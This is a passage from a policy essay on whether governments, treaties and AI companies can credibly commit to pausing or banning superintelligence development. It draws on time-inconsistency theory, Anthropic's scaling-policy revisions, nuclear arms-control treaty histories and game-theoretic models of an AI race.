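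A supermajority rule is the strongest protection on paper, but it would be weak in an ordinary American law because a later Congress could repeal the rule by the usual procedure and then lift the ban.

An independent panel could judge technical evidence better than a legislature, and long fixed terms would make its members harder to pressure. Lawmakers would still have to decide what effect the panel's approval has. Underhill and Ayres describe a similar choice in sunset clauses, where meeting a condition can either determine automatically whether a law expires or only allow the legislature to act. If the panel's approval ended an AI ban automatically, companies would concentrate their lobbying on its few members. If Congress also had to vote, companies would need to persuade both the panel and Congress, and the ban would be harder to end even when the evidence supported ending it.

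A panel would also keep the restart date uncertain, which reduces the reward for stockpiling chips. But the uncertainty would shrink as favorable evidence accumulated, and companies would start preparing once they expected approval. They would gain less from preparing if regulators raised the permitted size of training runs in steps, because a company that had stockpiled chips would have to leave many of them out of its first run.

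## Can a government or a company credibly promise a pause or a ban?

No government can guarantee that a ban will last forever or that a pause will be short, because later leaders may decide otherwise. But a government can make either promise harder to break by writing it into law and building institutions around it. Companies have weaker ways to bind themselves. Anthropic made the best-known corporate promise to pause, then withdrew it in February 2026, before its models reached the levels at which keeping it would have been hardest.

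### Promises that stop making sense

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain power by giving up choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so the enemy has good reason to believe it will fight. Burning the bridge is an example of a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because the people who made it can't break it later or because breaking it would leave them worse off.

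*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed why even a well-meaning government struggles to make such promises credible. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for levees there. If people build anyway, its best policy will then be to pay for levees to protect them. People can foresee this, so they build. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The policy that is best to announce may not be best to carry out later, even if the government was sincere and its values have not changed.

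A permanent ban on superintelligence is hard to promise credibly because it requires giving up little while nobody can build superintelligence and a great deal once somebody can. Companies that expect a future Congress to repeal the ban may prepare for that, which makes repeal more likely. Suppose a company can keep a team ready for $1 billion a year, and that being ready on the day of repeal would be worth $20 billion. Keeping the team is worth the money if the chance of repeal is above 5 percent a year. If most companies keep teams and lobby, that chance might be 8 percent, and if most have disbanded them, 2 percent. Either expectation would then be self-fulfilling, and the ban would have about an 82 percent chance of surviving ten years if companies expect it to last, but 43 percent if they don't.

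People can doubt a short pause for the opposite reason, that it might be extended. A government that announces a six-month pause wants companies to keep their researchers and finish their data centers, so it has good reason to promise a prompt restart. Once companies have spent the money, the government has less to lose by extending the pause. By then, officials at a new regulator, companies that are catching up and workers who fear for their jobs may want a longer pause. Politicians also know that voters would blame them for a disaster in the month after a restart but would hardly notice if a medical discovery came a year late.

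Even a government that lifted a pause on time could not promise that the industry would recover. Writing on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who worry about AI, wolajacy (2026) predicts in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause would probably scare off investors and cause an "AI winter", a long slump in funding. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks a stop is unlikely to last extremely long, because people won't forget such a promising technology. Both could be right if the industry recovered after a slump of several years.

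### "Permanent" means until repeal

A legislature generally can't bind its successors. If it could, one year's majority could govern indefinitely, whatever later voters wanted. In 2011 Britain's Parliament placed a mild limit on itself with a law that required two-thirds of MPs to approve most early elections. In 2019 Boris Johnson's government couldn't get two-thirds, so it used a simple majority to pass a separate law setting an election date. Parliament repealed the 2011 law in 2022.

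Repeal is harder in the United States, where the House, the Senate and the president usually have to agree. In 2017 Republicans controlled all three and had campaigned for years against the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law. Even a partial repeal, which needed only a simple majority, failed in the Senate by 51 votes to 49. The need for agreement would make an American ban on superintelligence harder to pass and to repeal than a British one.

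Congress can also make a ban ineffective without repealing it. In 2014 it stopped the Justice Department from spending money to block state medical marijuana laws, but left the federal prohibition in force. A superintelligence ban would need inspectors and technical staff, so a Congress that opposed it could end it in practice by cutting their budget.

### Making a reversal expensive

Lawmakers can raise the cost of breaking a promise in several ways, and a temporary pause can use some of them.

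| Obstacle to reversal | Effect | Use in a temporary pause |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional rule | Changing it takes far more votes than an ordinary law | Possible, but adoption could take longer than the pause |
| Criminal penalties | Deter people from breaking the limit while it lasts | Yes |
| Dedicated agency | Gives the limit defenders with a budget | Yes, but they may seek an extension |
| Dismantled facilities | Companies would have to rebuild before restarting | No, since it contradicts the promise to restart |
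| Lost expertise | Companies would have to retrain people | Only if the pause lasts for years |
| Compensation contracts | The government pays if it breaks its word | Yes, to guarantee the end date |

A constitutional rule is the strongest legal protection, but even that can fail. The Eighteenth Amendment banned the sale of alcohol in the United States from January 1920. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had helped write it, said it had as much chance of repeal as a hummingbird had of flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. The states ratified its repeal in 1933.

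Constitutions can protect temporary rules too. The original US Constitution prohibited Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808 and prohibited amendments to that clause until then. The rule held for its full term, and Congress's ban took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day allowed.

Criminal penalties do little to prevent repeal, but they make a limit more believable while it is in force. They can also remain effective until the end of a pause. Under American federal law, the expiry of a temporary statute does not cancel penalties incurred under it, unless the statute says it does. If an engineer trained a forbidden model in the final week of a pause, prosecutors could therefore still charge the engineer after the pause ended.

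A limit is hardest to reverse when facilities have been dismantled and expertise has been lost, because no vote can restore them quickly. American weapons laboratories stopped making a warhead material code-named Fogbank around the end of the 1980s, and later took years to relearn how. A ban on superintelligence alone would not have this protection, because companies would keep using the same kinds of chips and researchers for ordinary AI. To gain it, the ban would also have to cover frontier training or chips.

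Contracts can make a pause's promised end date more believable. In the 1980s, American regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by offering them favorable accounting rules. Congress withdrew the rules in 1989, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) that the government was liable for damages, although Congress remained free to change the law. A government could likewise agree to compensate AI companies for every month that a pause overran. A permanent ban would be harder to guarantee this way, because the general public would lose if the ban ended, and their compensation would be hard to calculate.

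### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, in September 2023. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly" required the company to "temporarily pause training" if its safety measures fell behind. Williams and Freund, two researchers at the think tank GovAI, write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

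Anthropic's promise always had an exception. At first, the company could loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise.

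Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason for not promising to pause alone. If one careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. But the policy says this situation "has not yet arisen".

In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies could finish. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone, since the research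 organization RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" in a report.

This is close to a textbook case of time inconsistency. The promise was easy to make in 2023, when Anthropic's models were essentially chatbots, and the company hoped it would encourage others to follow. By 2026, keeping it could have made Anthropic lose its position in the race. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Ulysses did to resist the Sirens. Schelling would have said that the purpose of such a commitment is to prevent a change of course.

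Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now treat every AI company's safety promises as worthless. Williams and Freund are more forgiving. They note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer honesty to a commitment nobody would keep, which implies that the original promise was never very credible. But they also think a real pause would have been a more credible signal of danger than a report that admits high risk while defending a release.

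Anthropic still makes narrower promises to delay. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it says it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead. The delay might be short. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects the company's usable lead to be less than a month. If all its leading competitors can make strong safety cases, Anthropic also promises to match them, and to delay its own models until it can.

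Anthropic judges for itself whether either situation applies, and it can rewrite the promises quickly. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic can publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. It issued four versions between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Congress would at least have to vote in public to repeal a ban.

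### The six-week delay

By September 2026 Amodei wanted to slow AI development, but not stop it. In his first essay on pacing, he says a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. To make promises about pace verifiable, he proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, as some banks do with government supervisors. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators. The evaluators can report that the company has broken a promise, but they can't prevent it from changing the promise.

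On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei explained that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to Faisal (2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*).

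The six-week delay probably slows dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median slowdown of two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the delay, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic stopped one stage of work on one model while its other research continued.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve future ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a version of the same forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would lose little because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 126-day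 delay estimated for a 60-day wait is well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

Critics disagree about how far Anthropic's actions support its promises. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate and objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage, in which case the pause would have done little to slow its work. Another replied that if the pause were a sham, an employee would probably expose it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

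In the November essay, Amodei makes the much larger promise, in passing, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But its leaders would have to reach that conclusion when they had the most to lose by stopping, and nobody outside the company could make them reach it. They would also face the "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies describe in their July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

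A company could instead stop first. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company halt research on new capabilities, move its staff to safety and products, and resume if no other company joins it. He argues that promising to stop once others do is not simply an easier version of this, because executives would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their competitors, which companies seldom do. Outsiders can also check an existing halt more easily than a company's reasons for not starting one.

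### Who would believe which promise?

A short pause set by law, with a fixed expiry date, is the easiest of these promises to believe. The lawmakers who pass a six-month pause will mostly still be in office when it ends, so they are unlikely to repeal it early. AI companies and investors are the most likely to doubt that it will end on time. The expiry date would reassure them, and a compensation contract would add to that reassurance.

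Nobody should expect a ban to last forever, but a company deciding whether to fund a five-year research program only needs to know whether the ban will probably outlast the program. A ban may also be more credible than a pause to people who distrust the officials who would judge whether the conditions for ending the pause had been met.

Company promises are least believable to outsiders, who can't see most of the work and have no vote on policy changes. Employees can see more, so a delay like Anthropic's may persuade them but not outside critics. Foreign governments have reason to doubt US laws as well as company promises, because Congress can repeal a pause or a ban without consulting them.

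## What do treaties show about duration, withdrawal and extension?

A treaty's stated length is a poor guide to how long it will last. The United States withdrew from two arms-control treaties that had no end date, while the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which began with a 25-year term, is still in force after more than half a century. The 25-year term was a concession to governments that hesitated to give up nuclear weapons indefinitely. Governments that would not sign a permanent superintelligence treaty might similarly sign one with an end date.

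### How countries leave treaties

Governments can give a treaty any length they agree on. Many treaties also have a withdrawal clause, which lets a country leave after giving notice, usually of six or twelve months. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets default rules for treaties that leave these matters out. A treaty without an end date continues until all its members agree to end it. If it has no withdrawal clause either, a country can't leave unless the members meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, the country must give at least twelve months' notice.

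The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Terminating Treaties*, describes how the lawyers who prepared these rules disagreed about which treaties imply a right to withdraw. One of them, Humphrey Waldock, proposed in 1963 that disarmament treaties with no mention of withdrawal should continue indefinitely. The final text left out his proposal, but a government could use the same argument to hold others to a superintelligence treaty with no withdrawal clause.

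A country that can't legally leave a treaty may still ignore its obligations. In 1997 North Korea tried to quit the main United Nations treaty on civil and political rights, which has no withdrawal clause. UN officials replied that it could not, and North Korea eventually resumed submitting reports. It formally remained a member, but this brought no obvious benefit to North Koreans.

Arms-control treaties usually let a country leave if it decides that extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It generally has to explain its reasons, but it judges for itself whether they are good enough. A treaty of unlimited duration that requires six months' notice therefore legally binds a country only for the next six months. The notice period gives other members time to respond, and a country remains responsible for any breaches it committed before leaving.

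Withdrawals from treaties are uncommon but not extraordinary. Among 5,416 multilateral agreements, Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004. They came from only 191 agreements, an average of eight each, so most treaties lost no members and a few lost many. This is weak evidence that a superintelligence ban would hold, because governments have little reason to leave undemanding treaties, and a ban would eventually require a great deal of them.

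Governments also use withdrawal to bargain. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1980s, then rejoined both after pressing them to change. A country could likewise threaten to leave an AI treaty unless the others raised the limit on training compute.

### Why governments choose fixed terms

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied 234 randomly selected agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of her book about them, she reports that the typical agreement has an end date. Over 80 percent of the economic agreements had one, as did just over half of the environmental ones.

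Koremenos argues that governments use fixed terms because they can't foresee who will gain from an agreement. An end date protects countries that turn out to lose and lets everyone renegotiate with better information. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) found that governments choose fixed terms more often when they are more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less often when such terms are more burdensome. Koremenos argues that when uncertainty is high enough, governments may not reach any agreement without an end date.

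As an invented example, suppose a government sees a 60 percent chance that a treaty will benefit it by 10 units a year and a 40 percent chance that it will harm it by 20 units a year, and will know which after five years. Over twenty years, a treaty it could never leave has an expected value of −40 units (20 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20)), so it refuses to sign. If the treaty instead expires after five years and the members renew it only if it has turned out well for that government, the government expects to lose 10 units in the first five years and gain 90 in the next fifteen, for a total of +80.

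A withdrawal clause can have the same effect if the penalties for leaving are small. In this example, the government would sign an unlimited treaty as long as it expected the sanctions and lost trust from withdrawing to total less than 200 units, which is what it would lose in ten years under a bad treaty. Heavier penalties would keep members in but discourage governments from joining.

The effects of superintelligence are highly uncertain, so Koremenos's theory seems to favor a fixed term. But the theory also assumes that governments learn from experience. In her earlier paper, *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, governments resolve their uncertainty over time as they see how an agreement divides the gains. After five years of a superintelligence ban, they would know more about what it cost their companies. They might still know little more about whether superintelligence would have cured diseases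 or killed everyone, so they could repeat the original argument at each renewal.

Her sample also mixes many kinds of agreement, and treaties that ban a whole class of weapons mostly have no end date, including those on biological weapons, chemical weapons and landmines. Uncertainty may not be the only influence, since *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing laws and institutions also affect the choice of duration. And a short term doesn't have to mean a weak promise, a point Koremenos makes in the title of a later article, *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019).

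### The 25-year compromise

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons but must negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire any, and in return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology.

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to be permanent, and their matching drafts of August 1967 had no end date. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, Italy, West Germany and other Western European countries insisted on a limit because they were unsure how well the treaty would work. West Germany also depended on NATO for protection, and NATO's members would be free to leave from 1969. A permanent promise not to acquire nuclear weapons could have left West Germany with neither its own weapons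 nor an ally that had them.

Even 25 years seemed too long to some governments. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* quotes Australia's prime minister as opposing "giving up the nuclear option" for that long because he couldn't know how the situation would develop. Spain proposed a 20-year term.

A declassified history released by the U.S. Department of State describes how the United States and the Soviet Union settled the wording on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 1968. The Soviets proposed that a conference meet 25 years after the treaty came into force and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They also deleted from the American draft two sentences that would have let any country leave after the conference. The American negotiator, Adrian Fisher, objected that countries would then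 have to rely on the majority or on the ordinary withdrawal clause. The Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, replied that after 25 years it wouldn't matter how anyone described withdrawal.

The Americans accepted the Soviet wording to present a complete treaty. Italy then asked for a right to withdraw every 25 years, but the final text didn't include it. As a result, the conference could choose how long to extend the treaty but could not end it. A government that signed because of the 25-year term had also agreed that a majority could later make the treaty permanent.

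Italy and West Germany signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975, and Australia ratified in 1973. This fits the idea that an end date makes states more willing to sign, but it doesn't prove it. The Europeans had also won concessions on inspections, and the United States had given West Germany special assurances about its security. Italy and West Germany might have joined a permanent treaty eventually, though probably after a longer dispute.

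### How the NPT became permanent

When the conference met in New York in April 1995, the NPT had more than 170 members. Selezneva (2025), in *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension*, estimates that any proposal needed at least 86 votes. American and Canadian surveys before the conference found about 80 countries in favor of indefinite extension and another 15 or 16 leaning that way. One American estimate, from September 1994, was only 50 to 60 countries.

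Most of the doubters belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 110 mainly developing countries. They thought the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm, and many saw the coming vote as a rare chance to press them to do more. The Acronym Institute explains that many countries without nuclear weapons considered the treaty's reviews and a periodic vote on extension their only leverage.

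They proposed several kinds of limited extension:

- Nigeria suggested a single extension of 10 to 15 years.
- Mexico's chief negotiator on the issue, Miguel Marín-Bosch, favored a term of perhaps 10 years, during which the nuclear powers should achieve a worldwide ban on nuclear weapons.
- South Africa floated an endless series of fixed periods, with a vote needed to begin each new one.
- Some countries wanted about two years, followed by another conference once a nuclear test ban was in place. This idea got little support, because the treaty provided for only one extension conference.

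The United States and Russia campaigned together for indefinite extension. The American ambassador Thomas Graham visited more than 50 countries and met members of the Non-Aligned Movement one at a time to avoid facing them as a bloc. The White House also courted South Africa, whose support Selezneva attributes to Vice President Al Gore's dealings with Thabo Mbeki, then its deputy president. American officials feared that winning by only a narrow majority would leave the treaty with too little authority.

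South Africa and Indonesia then offered a bargain that paired indefinite extension with stronger reviews every five years and a list of nuclear disarmament goals, including a finished test ban treaty by September 1996. A Canadian ambassador called the aim "permanence with accountability". Arab states also obtained a resolution endorsing a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The conference adopted the package without a vote, on the grounds that everyone accepted that a majority supported indefinite extension (Kimball and Rydell, 2020, *The NPT in 1995*).

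The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent at once, but the disarmament goals depended on what governments did later. The test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never taken effect. The United States and Russia scrapped thousands of old warheads, but no treaty banned the production of material for new ones. Non-nuclear states could complain at every review, but they could no longer threaten to withhold an extension. A country that feared falling behind under a superintelligence treaty might remember this and insist on getting its share of the benefits before it agreed to make the treaty permanent. It might also notice that the Europeans' 25-year limit did not keep the Non-Proliferation Treaty from becoming permanent.

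### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed it needed to wait only one more day, not the usual three months. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

The 1995 extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the withdrawal clause unchanged, so North Korea kept its right to leave. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, but the country kept its weapons and built more. No other country followed it out of the treaty over the next two decades. That is a good record for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, because the treaty is still valuable to its other members when one more country has them. A superintelligence treaty could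 lose its value for everyone else if a single country left and succeeded in building superintelligence.

### Treaties that ended and treaties that lasted

| Treaty | Stated length | In force | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Unlimited | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Unlimited | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew |
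| START I | 15 years, renewable | 1994–2009 | Expired |
| New START | 10 years, plus an extension of up to 5 | 2011–2026 | Extended once, then expired |
| NPT | 25 years, then unlimited | Since 1970 | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Landmine ban | Unlimited | Since 1999 | Five countries gave notice in 2025 |
| Antarctic mining ban | No end date | Since 1998 | Members can call a review from 2048 |

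The ABM Treaty limited American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles, so that neither side could hope to survive a nuclear war it had started. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal, because he wanted to build defenses against countries such as North Korea. He didn't ask Congress to approve, and 32 members of the House of Representatives sued him without success. A future president could probably leave a superintelligence treaty in the same way. If Congress had also written the ban into American law, that law would remain in force until Congress repealed it.

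Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Trump administration withdrew in August 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such weapons. An AI treaty could also fail because one party accuses another of violating it or because a rival has not joined, even if its term is unlimited.

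New START limited the number of long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy. It allowed only one extension, which the two countries used in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired. Russia suspended its participation two years later, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension, and Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

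The two treaties of unlimited duration that the United States left had lasted about 30 years each, and the two that expired had lasted 15. Four treaties are too few to establish a pattern, and neither unlimited treaty would necessarily have ended sooner with a fixed term. But a treaty with an end date can lapse because nobody has negotiated a replacement in time, even if neither side has chosen to leave. When START I expired in December 2009, both governments wanted a new treaty, yet for more than a year Americans had no right to inspect Russian nuclear bases.

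A strong moral objection to a weapon doesn't prevent withdrawals either. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine ban. They had joined when a Russian invasion seemed remote.

### The Antarctic mining ban

The Antarctic mining ban has no end date, although it is often said to expire in 2048. It is part of an environmental agreement that governments signed in Madrid in 1991. Three years earlier, they had adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict rules, but Australia and France refused to ratify it and pushed for a ban instead.

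Until 2048, the ban on Antarctic mining can change only if every country with a vote in Antarctic affairs agrees. After that, any one of them can call a conference, but three-quarters of them would still need to ratify a change to lift the ban, including every country that had a vote in 1991, and binding rules on mining would have to be in place. The United States objected to being locked in, so the negotiators added a way to withdraw. If a conference adopts a change and it hasn't taken effect within three years, a country can give notice and leave two years later.

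This design postpones the argument over the ban for decades without setting a date for the ban to end. It might appeal to governments that want a long superintelligence ban but won't accept one they can never revisit. The design hasn't been seriously tested, though, because mining companies can find minerals far more cheaply elsewhere. A ban on superintelligence could face enormous commercial pressure long before its fiftieth year.

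### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025 would be "of unlimited duration". Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, intend the halt to end eventually. They suggest some possible conditions for lifting it, such as a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, but the treaty's article on duration doesn't include any. As written, the restrictions would therefore stay until the treaty's Executive Council changed them by consensus. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and each would have a veto.

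Scher and colleagues argue for a long halt because nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe, and a pause of about five years might not be enough. Governments would also need time to deal with other dangers, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues point out that leaders could still end an unlimited halt early if the work went well. All members would meet to review the treaty every three years, compared with every five for the NPT, because AI changes quickly.

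The draft borrows the usual "supreme interests" wording on withdrawal but makes leaving much harder:

| | NPT | Draft superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Three months | Twelve months |
| What a country must give up | Nothing specified | Its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment |
| After it leaves | Free of the treaty's obligations | Members may still act against it, as a last resort with military force, if it tries to build superintelligence |

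The long notice period matters because a country could otherwise leave and advance its AI before others responded. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading Chinese company could catch up with American ones in about six months if the United States paused alone. Their proposal would also let the council cap AI chip production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then withdraw.

These terms go beyond any withdrawal clause that Scher and colleagues found in earlier treaties. They would probably deter a small country, but the United States or China seems very unlikely to hand over its chips because a treaty required it. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions didn't stop North Korea. They suggest that governments could add stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several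 countries keep renewing their licenses.

The penalties could also put governments off joining. In the earlier example, a government signed an unlimited treaty only if it expected to lose less than 200 units by leaving. Losing its most advanced computers and risking an attack could be a far greater loss than that. A government that was sure superintelligence would be catastrophic might accept these terms, since it would never want to leave, but an undecided one would have reason to stay out.

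*A Narrow Path* aims to prevent the development of superintelligence for twenty years, close to the length of the NPT's first term. In 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which countries would stop dangerous training only once AI came close to escaping human control. This would require less of governments at first, but they would later have to agree that the danger had arrived, just when they had the most to lose by stopping.

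No published draft of a superintelligence treaty appears to copy the NPT's formula of a fixed term followed by a majority vote to extend. A treaty using that formula could run for ten years, for example, and then require its members to choose between another ten years and an indefinite extension. It would need a rule, which the NPT lacked, for what happens if no option wins a majority. If the treaty lapsed, every country would be free to resume development at once, and each would have an incentive to prepare in advance. Withdrawal, by contrast, releases only one country, and the remaining members could still respond together.

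## Would the United States and China more readily accept a permanent or a temporary limit?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI's risks, but neither has offered to stop or slow its own development. If they negotiated a limit, game theory suggests that a temporary one would be easier to agree on, but a permanent one would be easier to enforce. The leading country would usually prefer a pause because it could still win the race afterward, while the trailing country would often prefer a permanent ban because a ban would keep it from losing. These preferences can reverse if the trailing country expects to overtake the leader, or if superintelligence would still be dangerous after the pause.

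### Why a longer agreement can be harder to reach

Game theorists call the weight that countries give to their later dealings the shadow of the future. A long shadow helps countries keep an agreement, because a country that cheats loses many years of benefits. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts this but points out that countries must agree on terms before they can enforce them. A long shadow slows that bargaining, because each country holds out for better terms when it expects to be bound by them for a long time.

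In his model, two countries both prefer either of two deals to no deal, but they disagree about which deal is better. Each waits for the other to give in, and both suffer the costs of having no deal in the meantime. If neither gives in at once, the average wait is

(x − y) ÷ (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In this formula, x is the share of the yearly gains that the first country gets under the deal it prefers, y is its share under the other deal, r is the discount rate, and c₁ and c₂ are what each country loses per year without a deal. Suppose the shares are 60 and 40 percent, and each country's yearly loss equals half the total yearly gains. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the countries take 1.1 years on average to agree. At 2 percent, which means they care much more about the future, they take 5.6 years.

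Fearon extends the argument to deals that countries expect to be temporary. At a discount rate of 5 percent, getting better terms in a five-year deal is worth only 22 percent as much as getting them in a permanent one (1 − e^(−0.05 × 5)), and in a one-year deal only 5 percent as much. The United States and China would therefore have much less reason to hold out for better terms in a short pause.

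A permanent ban might give the United States and China less to argue about, though. A rule that nobody may build superintelligence treats both countries alike, whereas a pause on frontier training needs a starting date, a compute limit and rules for partly trained models, each of which could favor one side. If the countries' preferred versions of a permanent ban were only a quarter as far apart as their preferred versions of a five-year pause, they would have about as much to gain from holding out for their own version of either, even though the ban would last longer. They would still have to agree on inspections, which could be harder to settle for a ban because the inspections would have no end date.

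How long the countries expect a ban to last also matters more than what the treaty calls it. If both expect a "permanent" ban to collapse after ten years, holding out for better terms is worth only 39 percent as much as if they expected it to last forever. They would sign sooner, but would also have less to lose by cheating.

Enforcement in Fearon's model depends on how quickly each country can detect cheating and on whether it can still retaliate. A country that catches its rival violating a trade deal can raise its own tariffs the next month. But if the rival builds a superintelligence before it is caught, retaliation may be impossible. The long duration of a permanent ban therefore deters cheating only if inspectors can find a secret project before it succeeds.

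Fearon also argues that talks can fail because countries have no reason to bargain seriously when they expect any agreement to be unenforceable. An absence of negotiations over superintelligence therefore doesn't show that countries object to how long a limit would last.

### A model of the race

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* whether a country could want to stop developing superintelligence purely out of self-interest. Critics of a halt usually assume not, because the country that kept going would gain supremacy over the one that stopped. The paper's model has two countries, a leader and a follower, and each chooses once between racing and pausing.

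In the model used by Roussel and colleagues, a country that builds superintelligence safely gets 1 point and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its system, both countries lose C points. The model assigns no risk of losing control to a winner that paused first and a 15 percent risk to one that raced. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent figure on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction.

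Racing increases a country's chance of winning by an amount that depends on how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. If *s* is the chance that a country that races and wins keeps control (0.85 here) and σ measures the uncertainty, the gain in speed is B = (1 − s) ÷ σ.

Each country then has two thresholds for the cost of losing control. If its rival pauses, it should pause too when

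C ≥ W × (1 − e^(−B)) × p ÷ (1 − s) − 1

where p is the rival's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. If its rival races, it should pause only when

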